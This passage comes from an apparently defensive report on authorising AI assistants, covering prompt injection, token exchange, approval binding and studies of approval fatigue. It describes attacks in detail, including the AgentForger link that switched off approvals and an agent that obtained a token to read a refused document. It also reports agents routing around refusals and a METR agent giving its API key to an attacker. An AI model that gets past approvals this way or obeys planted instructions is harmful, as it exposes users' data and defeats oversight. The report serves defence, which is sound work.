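All these monitors need a clear task to compare the assistant's actions with. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user told the assistant to do whatever a document required, without naming an action. Almost any action can appear to belong to a task like that. An assistant handling a support mailbox usually has a similar standing instruction to deal with whatever comes in.

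The monitor's check also depends on whose task it uses. If it treats the sender of each message as the user, the stranger's task is to get the latest forecast. The assistant sends him the forecast, which matches the task exactly, so the monitor approves. If it treats the finance director as the user, it has no request from her to compare with, and it would have to refuse the chief financial officer too. Standing instructions about who may have forecasts would help only if the monitor could identify who was writing.

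*What Guides the Agent?* (2026) comes closer to an authorisation check. Its monitor estimates which instruction in the model's context led to an action, and identifies the provider of that instruction. It flags the action if:

`authority of the provider < authority required for the action`

The deployment's own policy sets both levels. This is the right comparison, and it would catch the planted line in the invoice if the policy gave invoices no authority. But the two plain requests have the same provider, the support mailbox, unless something has already verified who wrote to it.

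### What filters do well

Filters work best when the danger lies in the text itself. Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers are an example, since instructions for making a chemical weapon are dangerous whoever receives them, as is a password that should never appear in any answer. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to make models disclose protected information. A filter on the models' output let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model's own judgement eventually failed, the strongest after about 250 rounds. A revenue forecast is harder to protect this way because only some people are allowed to see it.

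Filters also reduce the number of injections that reach the model, and they stop careless attackers with little overhead. Nasr and colleagues still recommend them as a limited part of a broader defence. Surapani and colleagues would place them beneath an authorisation check that runs every time, because even a perfect detector of planted text can't show whether anyone authorised the requested operation.

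A filter's alarms can also help find attacks that it doesn't recognise. On the invented day at the mailbox, about one alarm in 11 is real, and a person could check them all in a few hours. If one is an injection from the stranger's address, the company has a reason to look up his other messages and may find his polite request for the forecast.

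## Carrying the requester's authority through the workflow

The file store can treat the chief financial officer and the stranger differently only if it receives evidence of which of them asked for the revenue forecast. In the mailbox example, it receives only the finance director's token. The remedy is to attach a credential that depends on the requester.

### Three ways to give an assistant access

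A company can let its assistant use a shared service account, the account of whoever built the workflow, or a credential issued for one requester and one task.

A service account belongs to a program. Companies often let several automations share one account that has enough permissions for all of them. The file store then checks whether the program is allowed to read the forecast, which it is, and logs the program's name no matter who made the request.

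The mailbox assistant uses its builder's account. The separate flow identities that Quinney describes in Google's Workspace Studio are a safer version of this arrangement. People who receive something from a flow can see the names of both the flow and its owner by default, according to Google's *Manage flow attribution visibility (beta)*, but they can't tell from either name who made the request.

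When the workflow uses a credential issued for the requester, the file store checks the permissions of whoever made the request, whether the officer or the stranger. Morey Haber, one of the security executives Alger quotes, recommends this arrangement, with short-lived tokens limited to what the task needs.

| | Shared service account | Builder's account | Credential for the requester and task |
|---|---|---|---|
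| Whose permissions does the file store check? | The program's | The finance director's | The requester's |
| What happens when the officer asks? | He gets the forecast | He gets the forecast | He gets the forecast |
| What happens when the stranger asks? | He gets the forecast | He gets the forecast | The file store refuses |
| Whose name is in the log? | The program's | The director's | The requester's and the assistant's |
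| What could a thief do with the credential? | Read whatever any of the automations can read | Read whatever the director let the workflow read | Carry out one task until the credential expires |

### OAuth tokens and scopes

OAuth is the usual way to let a program use a person's account on another service without knowing the password. The director signs in to an authorisation server and sees a request to let the assistant read her files. If she agrees, the server issues an access token, and the host sends it with each call to the file store.

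Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. They usually expire within minutes or hours. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the program can use, sometimes for months, to get new access tokens while the director is away.

Each token has one or more scopes, which are labels for kinds of access, such as `files.read` or `mail.send`. A token with only `files.read` lets the assistant open the director's files but not send anything. Scopes limit what the assistant can do, but they don't record who made the request.

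Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which contain statements called claims and are normally signed by the server. The `sub` claim identifies the person the token is about, `aud` identifies the service that should accept it, and `exp` gives the time it expires.

### Token exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines a way for a program to trade one token for another that suits its next call. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 8693.

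The exchange starts with a token that identifies the requester, and an email doesn't contain one. The mailbox assistant would therefore have to answer the officer's message with a link to the company's sign-in page. The rest could work like this:

1. The officer signs in, and the authorisation server issues a subject token, which identifies him. It can include a `may_act` claim, which names the support assistant as a program that may act for him.
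2. The host sends the server this subject token and an actor token, which identifies the assistant. It asks for a new token with the scope `forecast.read`, for use at the file store.
3. The server validates both tokens, checks the assistant against the `may_act` claim, and applies the company's policy. It may refuse, or grant less than the host requested.
4. The server issues the new token, and the host attaches it to the call that reads the forecast.
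5. The file store checks the token's signature, expiry time, intended service and scope. It then looks up whether the officer may read the forecast.

The new token might contain these claims:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://files.company.example",
  "exp": 1791370860,
  "scope": "forecast.read",
  "sub": "cfo@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "support-assistant" }
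}
```

The top-level `sub` claim identifies the person the program is acting for, and the `sub` inside `act` identifies the program. Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the assistant keeps its own identity while it uses some of the officer's rights. They contrast it with impersonation, in which the file store has no way to distinguish the assistant from the officer. A host that sends no actor token can get only an impersonation token. Such a token would still keep the forecast from the stranger, but the log would show that the officer opened the file himself.

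The stranger can't sign in, so the host has no subject token for him and can't start the exchange. If he is a supplier with an account on the company's portal, the exchange might succeed, but the file store would find that he has no right to the forecast.

The standard leaves several security decisions to each company, including whether a program must authenticate itself before exchanging tokens. Without that requirement, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others. A token requested with two scopes for two services covers all four combinations of scope and service, so it is safer for the host to request one token for reading the forecast and another for sending the reply. Haber goes further and argues that a workflow open to unauthenticated senders should never be able both to read sensitive data and to reply outside the company.

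### The intersection rule

Token exchange gives the company a way to identify the requester at each call, but the company still has to decide what the token should allow. A good rule is that an action needs the permission of all three parts of the request:

`effective permission = requester's ∩ assistant's ∩ task's`

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the result contains only the actions in all three sets. Suppose the officer may read everything in the table below, the assistant handles questions about forecasts and board papers, and the task is to send the latest forecast.

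| Action | Officer may? | Stranger may? | Assistant may? | Task needs it? | Result for the officer | Result for the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the forecast | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Refused |
| Read the board minutes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Refused | Refused |
| Read the payroll | Yes | No | No | No | Refused | Refused |

The two men on the first row differ only in their permissions as requesters. Workspace Studio in effect limits a flow to the permissions that its owner has and its tasks need, but it doesn't take the requester's permissions into account, so the stranger can still get the forecast from a narrowly limited flow.

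An intersection also limits the damage if one of the sets is too broad. If the host works out the task from the message, the stranger can claim that his task requires the payroll. The task's set would then include the payroll, but his own permissions would still exclude it.

The task's permissions are essential when the requester has broad permissions. In the example of the stranger's invoice with the planted instruction, both the director and the assistant are allowed to read the forecast. Only the task's permissions exclude it, so the host has to finalize those permissions before the model reads the invoices.

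The rule can also work for services that do things users can't do for themselves. A customer who asks where his parcel is has no access to the orders database, so he and the assistant have no database permissions in common. But the company can define a permission to see the status of one's own orders, and have a small program look up the answer with the program's own database account. The rule then applies to the customer's request, and the company has to trust the program to return only his orders. The check that Quarkslab added to its medical assistant enforced the same kind of limit by comparing the patient number with the login.

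### Replies that several people will read

People other than the requester may read the assistant's answer. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body. A chief financial officer adds an assistant to a channel in Slack, a workplace chat service. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. Using the officer's credentials, the assistant retrieves files that he may read, including executive salaries, and posts the answer to the whole channel.

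A token tied to the analyst would have prevented this. But if the officer had asked the question himself, his token would have covered the salaries, and everyone in the channel would still have seen them. The rule therefore needs the permissions of every reader:

`effective permission = reader 1's ∩ reader 2's ∩ … ∩ assistant's ∩ task's`

Kolhe wants the system to calculate this before the assistant fetches anything, so that the salaries never reach the model, rather than rely on a filter to recognise them in the finished answer. He says the calculation takes milliseconds but gives no test results. He also builds AI security products at Okta, an identity company that would benefit from the idea.

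A single outside guest could limit a channel's assistant to public data. Someone who joins later may also be able to read an answer that the system approved for the members at the time. The assistant could avoid both problems by replying privately, which would suit the officer but defeat the purpose of a shared channel.

The readers also include any computer that receives the data. Kolhe lists four serious vulnerabilities from 2025, and in three of them planted instructions made an assistant send data to an attacker's server. In one of these, Noma Security hid instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked Salesforce's Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent could send customer records to a domain that Salesforce still trusted. The domain's registration had lapsed, and buying it cost $5. Intersecting the permissions of the people in a channel would not have stopped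 this attack. To prevent it, the host would have to treat every destination, including a web address, as a reader with its own permissions.

### Chains of agents

An assistant may pass parts of a task to other agents. The narrowing of authority that Surapani and colleagues call for can be written with P₀ as the main agent's permission and P₁, P₂ and so on as those further along:

`P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …`

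Each set of permissions contains the next, so a hand-off can't add permissions. For example, if the sub-agent that summarises the forecast passes its summary to a translation agent, the translation agent needs no access to files.

Kolhe (2026) warns in *Control the Chain, Secure the System* that access tends to grow at each hand-off rather than narrow. He says 97% of non-human identities already have more privileges than they need. Token exchange permits narrowing but doesn't enforce it, because Jones and colleagues leave the rights in a new token to the authorisation server's policy.

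The standard can record the whole chain by nesting one `act` claim inside another, with the current agent outermost and the earliest innermost. The nested names are for information only, but the file store must consider only the current actor and the token's top-level claims when it decides whether to allow access. It therefore can't refuse a request on the grounds that an untrusted agent handled it two steps earlier.

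Delegations in real systems can branch and merge, as Surapani and colleagues point out, so they don't always form a simple chain. If one sub-agent works for the officer and the stranger at the same time, it holds two tokens and has to use the right one for each read. Hardy's compiler had the same difficulty with its two authorities. Running a separate copy of the sub-agent for each requester avoids this problem.

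Narrowing also can't control what a sub-agent gets a more powerful agent to do. Kolhe describes a vulnerability, Agent Session Smuggling, in which a sub-agent inserts a stock trade without the user's knowledge. In the mailbox example, a summarising agent that can't send mail could still return a "summary" that tells the main agent to send the forecast to someone else. The main agent's host should treat that text as untrusted, just as it should an invoice.

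### Requesters nobody can identify

Many workflows have to answer people who haven't signed in. The intersection rule still works if the company treats an unidentified requester as someone who may see only public data. Chris Radkowski of Pathlock, another of the executives Alger quotes, suggests that if a company wouldn't let an unauthenticated outsider query its finance data directly, it shouldn't let an AI workflow run the query for that person.

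The support mailbox could therefore start every conversation with a credential that opens only published documents, such as price lists and manuals. If the sender asks for anything else, the assistant would reply with the sign-in link. It should send the same reply whether or not the document exists, so that the stranger can't use it to find out what the company has. The officer would have to sign in before getting his forecast, which is a minor inconvenience.

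This protection depends on the sign-in identifying the requester correctly. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that ServiceNow's AI platform linked accounts using an email address and a secret built into the software. According to Kolhe, an attacker who knew someone's email address could impersonate them, even if they were an administrator with multi-factor authentication. The platform's agents would then work with the victim's full permissions, so later permission checks could work correctly and still allow the attacker's requests.

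Account recovery can't require a sign-in, so it needs some other proof of ownership, such as a match with the email address on record, which Instagram's support tool failed to check.

### What a check of the sender's domain proves

Noma's Sasi Levi suggests dropping all outside email, which suits an internal workflow but would make a support mailbox useless to customers. For a support mailbox, the company can instead check the sender's domain to decide which messages get only public data.

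Three standards are relevant to such a check. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a signature that receivers can verify with a key the domain publishes. DMARC checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the domain's owner say how receivers should handle mail that fails, though receivers decide whether to comply. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, edited by Herr and Levine (2026), is the current version of the DMARC standard and came out in May.

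If a message passes the check, the domain authorised it, but the check doesn't identify who wrote it, so an intern's message passes just as the officer's does. For mail sent within the company, the company's own server records which employee's account logged in. The workflow can use that record to look up the employee's permissions, although someone who has taken over the account will still pass.

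Abnormal AI's *CFO Impersonated to Request List of Outstanding Payments and Customer Contact Information* describes an attack that a domain check could have stopped. The attacker forged a chief financial officer's name and address in an email requesting financial records. The forged domain had no effective DMARC policy instructing receivers to reject such messages. The attacker had also set the reply address to an account at Mail.com, a free webmail service. An assistant that checked only the "From" line and then replied normally would send the records to that account, so the workflow also has to check the reply address.

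Attackers can also pass domain checks by sending mail from a trusted domain. In a campaign described in Cyberwarzone's *Google Cloud phishing bypasses email filters*, they used one of Google's own automation tools to send phishing emails from a Google address. A company's automations could create the same weakness if a stranger can get one automation to write to another, much as a trusted account relayed an attacker's command in Google's Agent Development Kit repository. A security executive quoted by Security Magazine advises companies to limit who can set up external emails.

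Levi phrased the check he described to IT Brew as an instruction to the workflow, but it should be ordinary code. To a model, the sender's address is just more text, and the model can't verify a DKIM signature by reading it. The sender can write a real executive's address in the display name, paste in a fake verification result, or argue that his message is an exception. Code can read the result from the company's mail server, compare the exact address and drop a message before it reaches the model. Levi would probably agree, since he also told IT Brew that guardrails on the model should never serve as the authorisation layer.

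### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The basic pieces are several years old, but developers haven't yet agreed on how to combine them for agents. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, says that existing standards have no consistent way to represent one party acting for another across different kinds of token. So companies invent their own conventions, and one company's service may not be able to interpret another's tokens.

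McGuinness's proposal keeps three identities separate. The `client_id` claim identifies the registered application, `sub` identifies the principal who authorised the action, and `act.sub` identifies the actor using that authority. He says services currently have to infer some of this from how the application is registered. The proposal also labels each party's type, so that a service's code can tell a person from an agent.

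In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) address longer chains, noting that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and validating the record of who passed authority to whom. They define six formats for that record, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. For example, a bank might send the full chain to its own services but only the current agent's name to an outside supplier.

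Both documents are drafts that individuals submitted to the IETF, and neither is a standard. McGuinness's draft expires on 1 November 2026 and the one by Prasad and colleagues on 17 December, unless they are renewed or the IETF takes them further. A company that builds on either one now may have to change its software later.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect assistants to tools, has had OAuth-based authorisation rules since 2025. Under the June 2025 edition, a tool server that uses these rules must accept only tokens issued for it, and must not pass the tokens it receives to other services. This prevents a token meant for one tool from working at another, but authorisation is optional in the protocol. The rules also apply to the account connected to the tool, so they wouldn't reveal that a stranger had written to the mailbox. Bühler and colleagues, cited by Surapani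 and colleagues, found that MCP servers often run with broad access to the machine they are on.

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on applying existing identity and authorisation standards to AI agents. The paper proposed a demonstration project and asked for comments.

### Coarse scopes and the cost of setting this up

OAuth scopes usually describe a type of access, not a particular document. A compromised Workspace Studio flow could reach its owner's whole mailbox even if it were limited to Gmail. A scope like the hypothetical `forecast.read` works only if the file store supports it. Otherwise, the company needs another program to check each document before releasing it.

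The requester's permissions also have to be correct. If the officer has always got his forecasts by asking the director, the file store may have no record that he is allowed to read them, and the new system would refuse him. Someone has to find and fix these gaps, and keep the records current as people change jobs. Kolhe likewise says that his own proposal would give wrong answers if the permissions were wrong.

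Bradley Smith of BeyondTrust told Alger that the engineering fixes Noma recommends "take quarters to land". That seems plausible, since every service the assistant uses has to accept the new tokens, and an older one may support only a single API key. In the meantime, the company can reduce the risk by limiting the account the mailbox uses now to public data, though the officer would then have to get his forecast some other way.

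Even correct permissions apply to one action at a time. An employee might be allowed to read each of a hundred customer records, but the company would object if an assistant combined them into one list for her. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on such aggregation as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

### Stolen tokens and the Salesloft Drift theft

A bearer token works for a thief as well as for its owner. The largest case involving an AI assistant's connections is probably the theft from Salesloft Drift, a marketing service whose chat agent connects to customers' accounts with Salesforce, Google Workspace and other providers. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, gives this sequence:

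1. Between March and June 2025, attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where they planted malicious workflows.
2. They then got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud service, and stole the OAuth tokens that Drift used to reach its customers' other services.
3. In August, they used the tokens to take business contacts, Salesforce data and API keys. The theft affected more than 700 organisations.

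The services accepted the tokens because they were valid, and the activity looked like Drift's normal work, so nobody had to trick the chat agent. Kolhe blames the tokens' long lifetimes, since many were months old and still active. By his own account, the attackers had already broken into two of Salesloft's systems, so he goes too far when he writes that they had no need to break in.

Shorter token lifetimes would probably have helped, but they are not enough. A thief who gets a refresh token may be able to keep obtaining new access tokens until someone revokes it. Tying credentials to a requester would limit the thief to the tokens for tasks in progress. But a connection that copies records overnight has no requester signed in, so it needs some lasting credential. Jones and colleagues allow refresh tokens for this kind of work, though they expect most token exchanges not to produce one.

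Revoking the officer's access may also take time to affect the assistant. A token exchange happens once and doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so cancelling the officer's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the one the assistant got from it. If the company dismisses him at ten o'clock and the assistant's token lasts until eleven, the assistant may still be able to read the forecast for an hour. The file store can prevent this by checking his current permissions at every call. A token that lasts one minute, like an example in the standard, keeps the delay short.

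The problem extends beyond Drift. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026), written by a security vendor, says attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to get into Google Workspace in the breaches at Vercel and Composio. It notes that such tokens still work after the victim resets their password. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google's threat analysts found more than 23,800 stolen secrets on a single server. In another case, an attacker asked an agent on an exposed dashboard at the research organisation METR for its API key, and the agent gave it to him. He used the key for about three weeks and spent what METR estimates was about $600,000 in credits. A host that kept the key out of the model's reach would have prevented that theft.

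Developers can also make a stolen token harder to use. McGuinness's draft applies an existing method that ties the token to a cryptographic key, and the service accepts the token only from a program that can prove it holds the key. A thief who copies the token from a log or a backup can't use it without the key, but one who controls the machine where the assistant runs may be able to use both from there.

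## Approvals: how they are forged, skipped or stretched, and how to bind them

When an action is too risky to leave to standing permissions, a company can require a person to approve it first. In the mailbox example, the finance director might have to approve every forecast before the assistant sends it. This brings in someone who knows the business, but it also gives an attacker something new to exploit, because the programs that act on her decision receive only a record of it. That record may cover more than she meant to approve, or it may exist even though she never made a decision.

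### What an approval has to fix

Shi and Mou (2026), in *When Approval Becomes Execution*, write the context of an approval as six items:

`C = (u, p, r, a, d, q)`

The table explains each letter in the tuple and adds an expiry time, which Shi and Mou also want a service to check.

| Item | In the mailbox example | What can go wrong if the approval leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| u, the requester | The chief financial officer | The stranger uses an approval meant for the officer |
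| p, the approver | The finance director | Someone with no right to release the forecast approves it |
| r, the resource | The October forecast, version 3 | The same approval opens the payroll |
| a, the action | Send a copy | The assistant deletes or publishes the file |
| d, the recipient | The officer's company address | The copy goes to the stranger |
| q, the purpose | Preparing for the board meeting | The officer reuses the approval for something the director would have refused |
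| Expiry | 10:30 today | The approval still works after the officer has left the company |

Purpose is the hardest item to enforce because code can compare two addresses but can't verify that the officer wants the forecast for the board meeting. Recording the purpose still helps the director decide, and an auditor can check it later.

### Approvals stretched to cover something else

Shi and Mou tested what happens when a service ignores most of these items. They entered a security competition set in a simulated office, where one service held documents and another issued approvals. Entrants could write the agent's task and add a "skill", a short file of extra instructions, but couldn't change the services. Their three targets were to export a top-secret document to a compliance address, to read that document, and to read a confidential workforce plan.

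They worded each task as routine office work and never told the agent to break a rule or impersonate anyone. All three tasks passed the competition's security reviews of the instructions and the skill. The agent then went through these steps:

1. It asked the document service for the document. The service refused, but its reply mentioned a field called `authorized_by`.
2. It asked the approval service for access, with a user called `user_003` as the approver, and received a token.
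3. It repeated the first request with the token in the `authorized_by` field, and the document service complied.

The token recorded an approver and a broad type of resource. Shi and Mou found no sign that the system checked whether the approver was allowed to release the document, or whether the token covered the specific requester, action, recipient and purpose. The document service accepted the token as sufficient regardless of what the approval was for.

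They repeated the experiment in 23 local runs. In nine runs of the original set-up, the agent always reached the token step. It then exported the document, which was the target action, in eight of them and opened the document's access log instead in the other. In 12 more runs, they removed one component at a time: the skill, the businesslike wording, the advice to request a token, or the instruction to stop afterwards. All 12 succeeded. Two tests that didn't involve documents never reached the token step.

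Removing the advice to request a token probably made no difference because the document service's refusal contained the same advice. This suggests that the attack worked because of the services rather than clever wording. Agents also normally look for another route after a refusal, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that they do so by design. Still, the experiment was small, with three tasks in one simulated office and only three runs for each removed component. Shi and Mou expect that a document service that checked the whole context would block the attack, but they didn't build one to test this.

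Approvals can also stretch to cover things the user didn't intend, even without an attacker. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, gives the example of a developer who lets Claude Code run `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves a set of changes to a project's history. Before each commit, a script called a hook automatically adds every changed file. The agent later runs exactly the approved command, and the commit includes a file the developer meant to leave out. This happened in nine of 20 runs. Wang had planted the hook, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary projects.

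Wang also tested approvals that lasted beyond their session and approvals given to one agent but used by a sub-agent. In both cases, the command can be identical to the one the developer approved.

### Approvals skipped with one link

In June 2026, the security company Zenity Labs reported a flaw in OpenAI's Workspace Agents that let an attacker bypass approvals. These agents can use services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive, and can run on a schedule. To create one, a user normally describes it to a conversational builder, connects its tools, decides which actions need her approval, tests it and publishes it. By default, the agent must ask before actions such as sending mail.

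The builder's web address could include starting instructions, and the page submitted them as soon as it loaded. An attacker could therefore put a complete set of orders in a link to the real ChatGPT site. The victim had to be logged in, have access to Workspace Agents and have connected at least one service earlier. In Zenity's demonstration, one click was enough for the builder to:

- create an agent and attach the services that the victim had already connected,
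- change the approval setting for Outlook to "Never ask",
- publish the agent and schedule it to run every five minutes,
- and start a preview, which acted on the victim's real accounts.

From then on, the agent took orders from the attacker's emails and sent back the results. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that Zenity then had the agent find a database password in Slack and email it to the attacker. The agent also used the victim's Teams account to send colleagues a link to a fake login page.

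Zenity calls the flaw AgentForger and classes it as cross-site request forgery, an old attack on websites. When a user logs in to a site, her browser stores a cookie that proves it, and the browser may attach that cookie to later requests to the site even if another site triggered them. A malicious page could therefore use her browser as a confused deputy, making it send her bank a properly logged-in transfer request that she never meant to make.

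Banks usually prevent this by putting a secret random value in their own forms and rejecting requests without it, since another site can't read the value. That defence alone might not have stopped AgentForger, because the builder's own page submitted the instructions. The page should have displayed them and waited for the user to press a button.

The second cause Zenity identifies is that the same instructions could change the approval settings. An approval rule that a prompt can switch off does not protect against a hostile prompt, however the prompt arrives. OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after Zenity reported it by removing the part of the web address that carried instructions. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that nobody detected any abuse. The published accounts don't describe any change to what the builder's instructions can alter.

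### Approvals that exist only in a file

An attacker may not need to tamper with the approval system if the agent accepts the attacker's claim that an approval exists. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated refunds. The user tells the agent to refund two orders if it has standing permission, and to ask first if it doesn't. The attacker controls the agent's memory file, which says that the user approved such refunds indefinitely.

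The file contains a supposed fact rather than an instruction. Fei and colleagues found that models rarely mark this kind of planted text as suspicious. The agent can't tell from the file alone whether the user ever said any such thing.

AGATE is a gate between the agent and its tools. It accepts permission only from the operator's configuration and from approval events reported by the host software, so no text can create an approval. An approval from the host applies to one session and one exact set of arguments. By default, it lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses.

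When the operator had allowed no tools in advance, AGATE refused the refund. But an operator who puts the refund tool on a general list of allowed tools has already authorised the call, and the forged note no longer meets an authorisation check. Zhang and colleagues ran 12 business scenarios with three such lists. The authorisation check refused 11 calls when the list was empty, but only five when it contained 22 tools. It also refused five when each scenario had its own minimal list, since even a short list has to include the tools for the task. (These figures count refusals, and some attacks may account for several.)

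AGATE also looks for text copied from untrusted sources, but this check was easier to get past. In one scenario, a forged note gave permission to delete mail permanently. The check blocked a call, but the agent rewrote the parameters and a later call to the simulated deletion tool went through. The check also interferes with legitimate work, because people often ask agents to copy text from one file to another. It blocked at least one call in six of 11 harmless file tasks, though Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of those tasks failed as a result.

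### Approvals given without reading

A genuine approval from the right person may still offer little protection if she didn't read what she approved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high rate isn't alarming in itself. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to refuse, though they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

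In an experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. At the overall rate, two people deciding independently would both approve the dangerous command about 75% of the time (0.864²), so requiring a second reviewer wouldn't help much.

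Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% leaves a lot of room for improvement before anyone could call manual review a strong defence. (Anthropic still recommends it for high-stakes changes to production systems.)

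People without software experience did somewhat better in an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who approved every action separately let through about 40% of the seven.

Yan also had some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left those decisions until the actions came up. They then let through about 60% of the excessive actions, nearly all by approving them when asked. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not make people any better at answering them.

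Approvals fail partly because the prompts tell users too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most common prompts, which show a single raw command, give the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give them enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

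A long record of approvals is weak evidence that somebody agreed to each action. *Let the Agent Do It?* attributes repeated approvals partly to fatigue and pressure to deliver. Even if the finance director has approved 200 forecasts this month, the company doesn't know whether she would have noticed one addressed to a stranger.

### Dialogs that misdescribe the action

Reading an approval dialog carefully doesn't help if the dialog is false. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) points out that in many coding agents, the agent itself writes the summary that the user approves. An attacker who controls the agent can therefore make it describe a dangerous command as harmless. The attacker can also hide the command in a long block of text, encode it so the user can't read it, or swap in a different command after the user approves. The security company Checkmarx named such attacks "Lies-in-the-Loop"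 in 2025. Vendors that received its report replied that the problem was not among the threats they were trying to address.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) gives an example from a web browser. An assistant asks the user to approve an action called "Save draft", a description it took from the label on a web page's button. The button actually starts a money transfer, but the user approves it because the request looks harmless.

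The proposed remedy is a card that the browser draws outside the page, where the page can't change it. The card makes "Deny" the most prominent choice and shows where each detail came from. For example, it flags a transfer recipient that came from the page rather than the user. In the mailbox example, the card would show the director that the address for the forecast came from an unverified email.

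Weng sets four conditions for a trustworthy approval. A trusted program must produce the description from the actual action, the description must include everything relevant to security, the agent must be unable to alter the display or answer for the user, and the system must carry out only the action the user approved. The first three conditions keep the attacker from deceiving the director, and the fourth keeps him from stretching her approval afterwards.

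### Binding an approval to one action

A company can combine these conditions with Shi and Mou's list of what an approval must fix. For the mailbox, the procedure could be:

1. **Record the call.** When the model proposes to send a forecast, the host pauses the call and records its exact parameters. These include a digest of the file, which is a short value that changes if the file changes. The requester's identity comes from a token exchange, not from his message.
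2. **Show it to the approver.** A program outside the model displays the parameters on a page that the model can't write to. It labels anything that the requester or the model wrote, including the stated purpose.
3. **Check the approver.** The director signs in, and the program confirms that she may approve this action.
4. **Sign the approval.** If she agrees, the program signs the following record with a key that the agent can't use:

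`approval = Sign(k, (u, p, r, a, d, q, t, n))`

5. **Recheck before acting.** The service that sends the forecast verifies the signature and compares the record with the call it has received. It also checks the time and whether the requester and the approver still have the necessary rights.
6. **Use it once.** As it starts the action, the service marks the approval as used. Any other call needs a new approval.

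Here k is the signing key, t is the expiry time, n is a number that never repeats, and the other letters mean the same as before.

In Shi and Mou's simulated office, step 5 would have exposed the mismatch between a broad token and the document the agent wanted. A forged note in a memory file would fail the same step because it has no signature. AgentForger could not have switched off the requirement by changing the agent's settings, because the service that carries out the action would enforce it. These protections all fail if the agent can reach the forecast by a route that skips the service's check.

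Limiting an approval to one use makes it harder to retry an action that fails. AGATE counts a use before the tool runs, so an approval can be used up on an email that never goes out. Its default of three uses makes retries easier, but an approved payment should not go out three times, so AGATE also requires another approval when it recognises a repeated request. For payments, it is safer to let the same approved request be retried under the same number n, with the service ensuring that only one transfer can result.

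### What binding doesn't solve

Wang built a prototype token that binds an approval to the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. When Wang replayed 118 recorded runs, the token stopped every case in which a sub-agent used another agent's approval. It also stopped every use of an approval from a different session, though Wang had constructed that test artificially. For the commit with the hook, the token changed the outcome in only one run out of 20. The command, arguments and agent all matched the approval, and the unwanted change happened later, inside a program that the token didn't check.

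To catch that change, the developer would have to approve the exact contents of the commit, and a check would have to compare the commit with the approved contents after the hook had run. The digest in step 1 allows the same check on the forecast, because it no longer matches if somebody replaces the file after the director approves it.

Some actions are also hard to describe accurately. Weng tested a prototype on 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary programs. It displayed a warning or reported that it couldn't inspect the command in 90% of cases, and passed the other 10% as harmless. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87% as impossible to inspect. A user who saw that many warnings would soon ignore them. An email with one attachment and one recipient is much easier to display accurately than a shell command, so this kind of approval works better for the mailbox than for a programming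 agent.

An approval request may show an action's exact parameters and still leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Planted text leads the agent to copy full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name are both correct, but neither shows the reviewer that the file contains the invoice rows the user wanted to keep private.

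Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review such requests, with 20 people using each of four displays. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
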